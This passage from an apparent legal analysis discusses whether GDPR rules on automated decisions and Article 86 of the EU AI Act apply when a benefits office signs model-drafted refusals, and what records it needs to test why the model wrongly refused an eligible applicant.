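The caseworker's part also affects whether the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions apply. A signature may not be enough to take a decision outside those rules. In an earlier case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, a draft that caseworkers almost always sign might count too, although a draft passed between colleagues differs from a score supplied by another company.

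If the GDPR does not apply, Article 86 of the AI Act may. Annex III of the Act includes access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and a system that assesses benefit claims should fall under it. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, but the office would have a weak case for exemption, because its model decided whether the applicant qualified as well as drafting letters.

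Explaining the refusal does not justify it. The applicant qualified under the rules, and the office can confirm this from her file without running the model. The office should correct the decision even if it never finds out why the model made the mistake.

To run the experiments, the office must have kept the exact prompt, the settings and access to the same version of the model. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, tests on its replacement may give different rates and will not show what influenced the original draft. If the supplier claims its part of the system prompt is a trade secret, the office cannot automatically withhold it under the GDPR.
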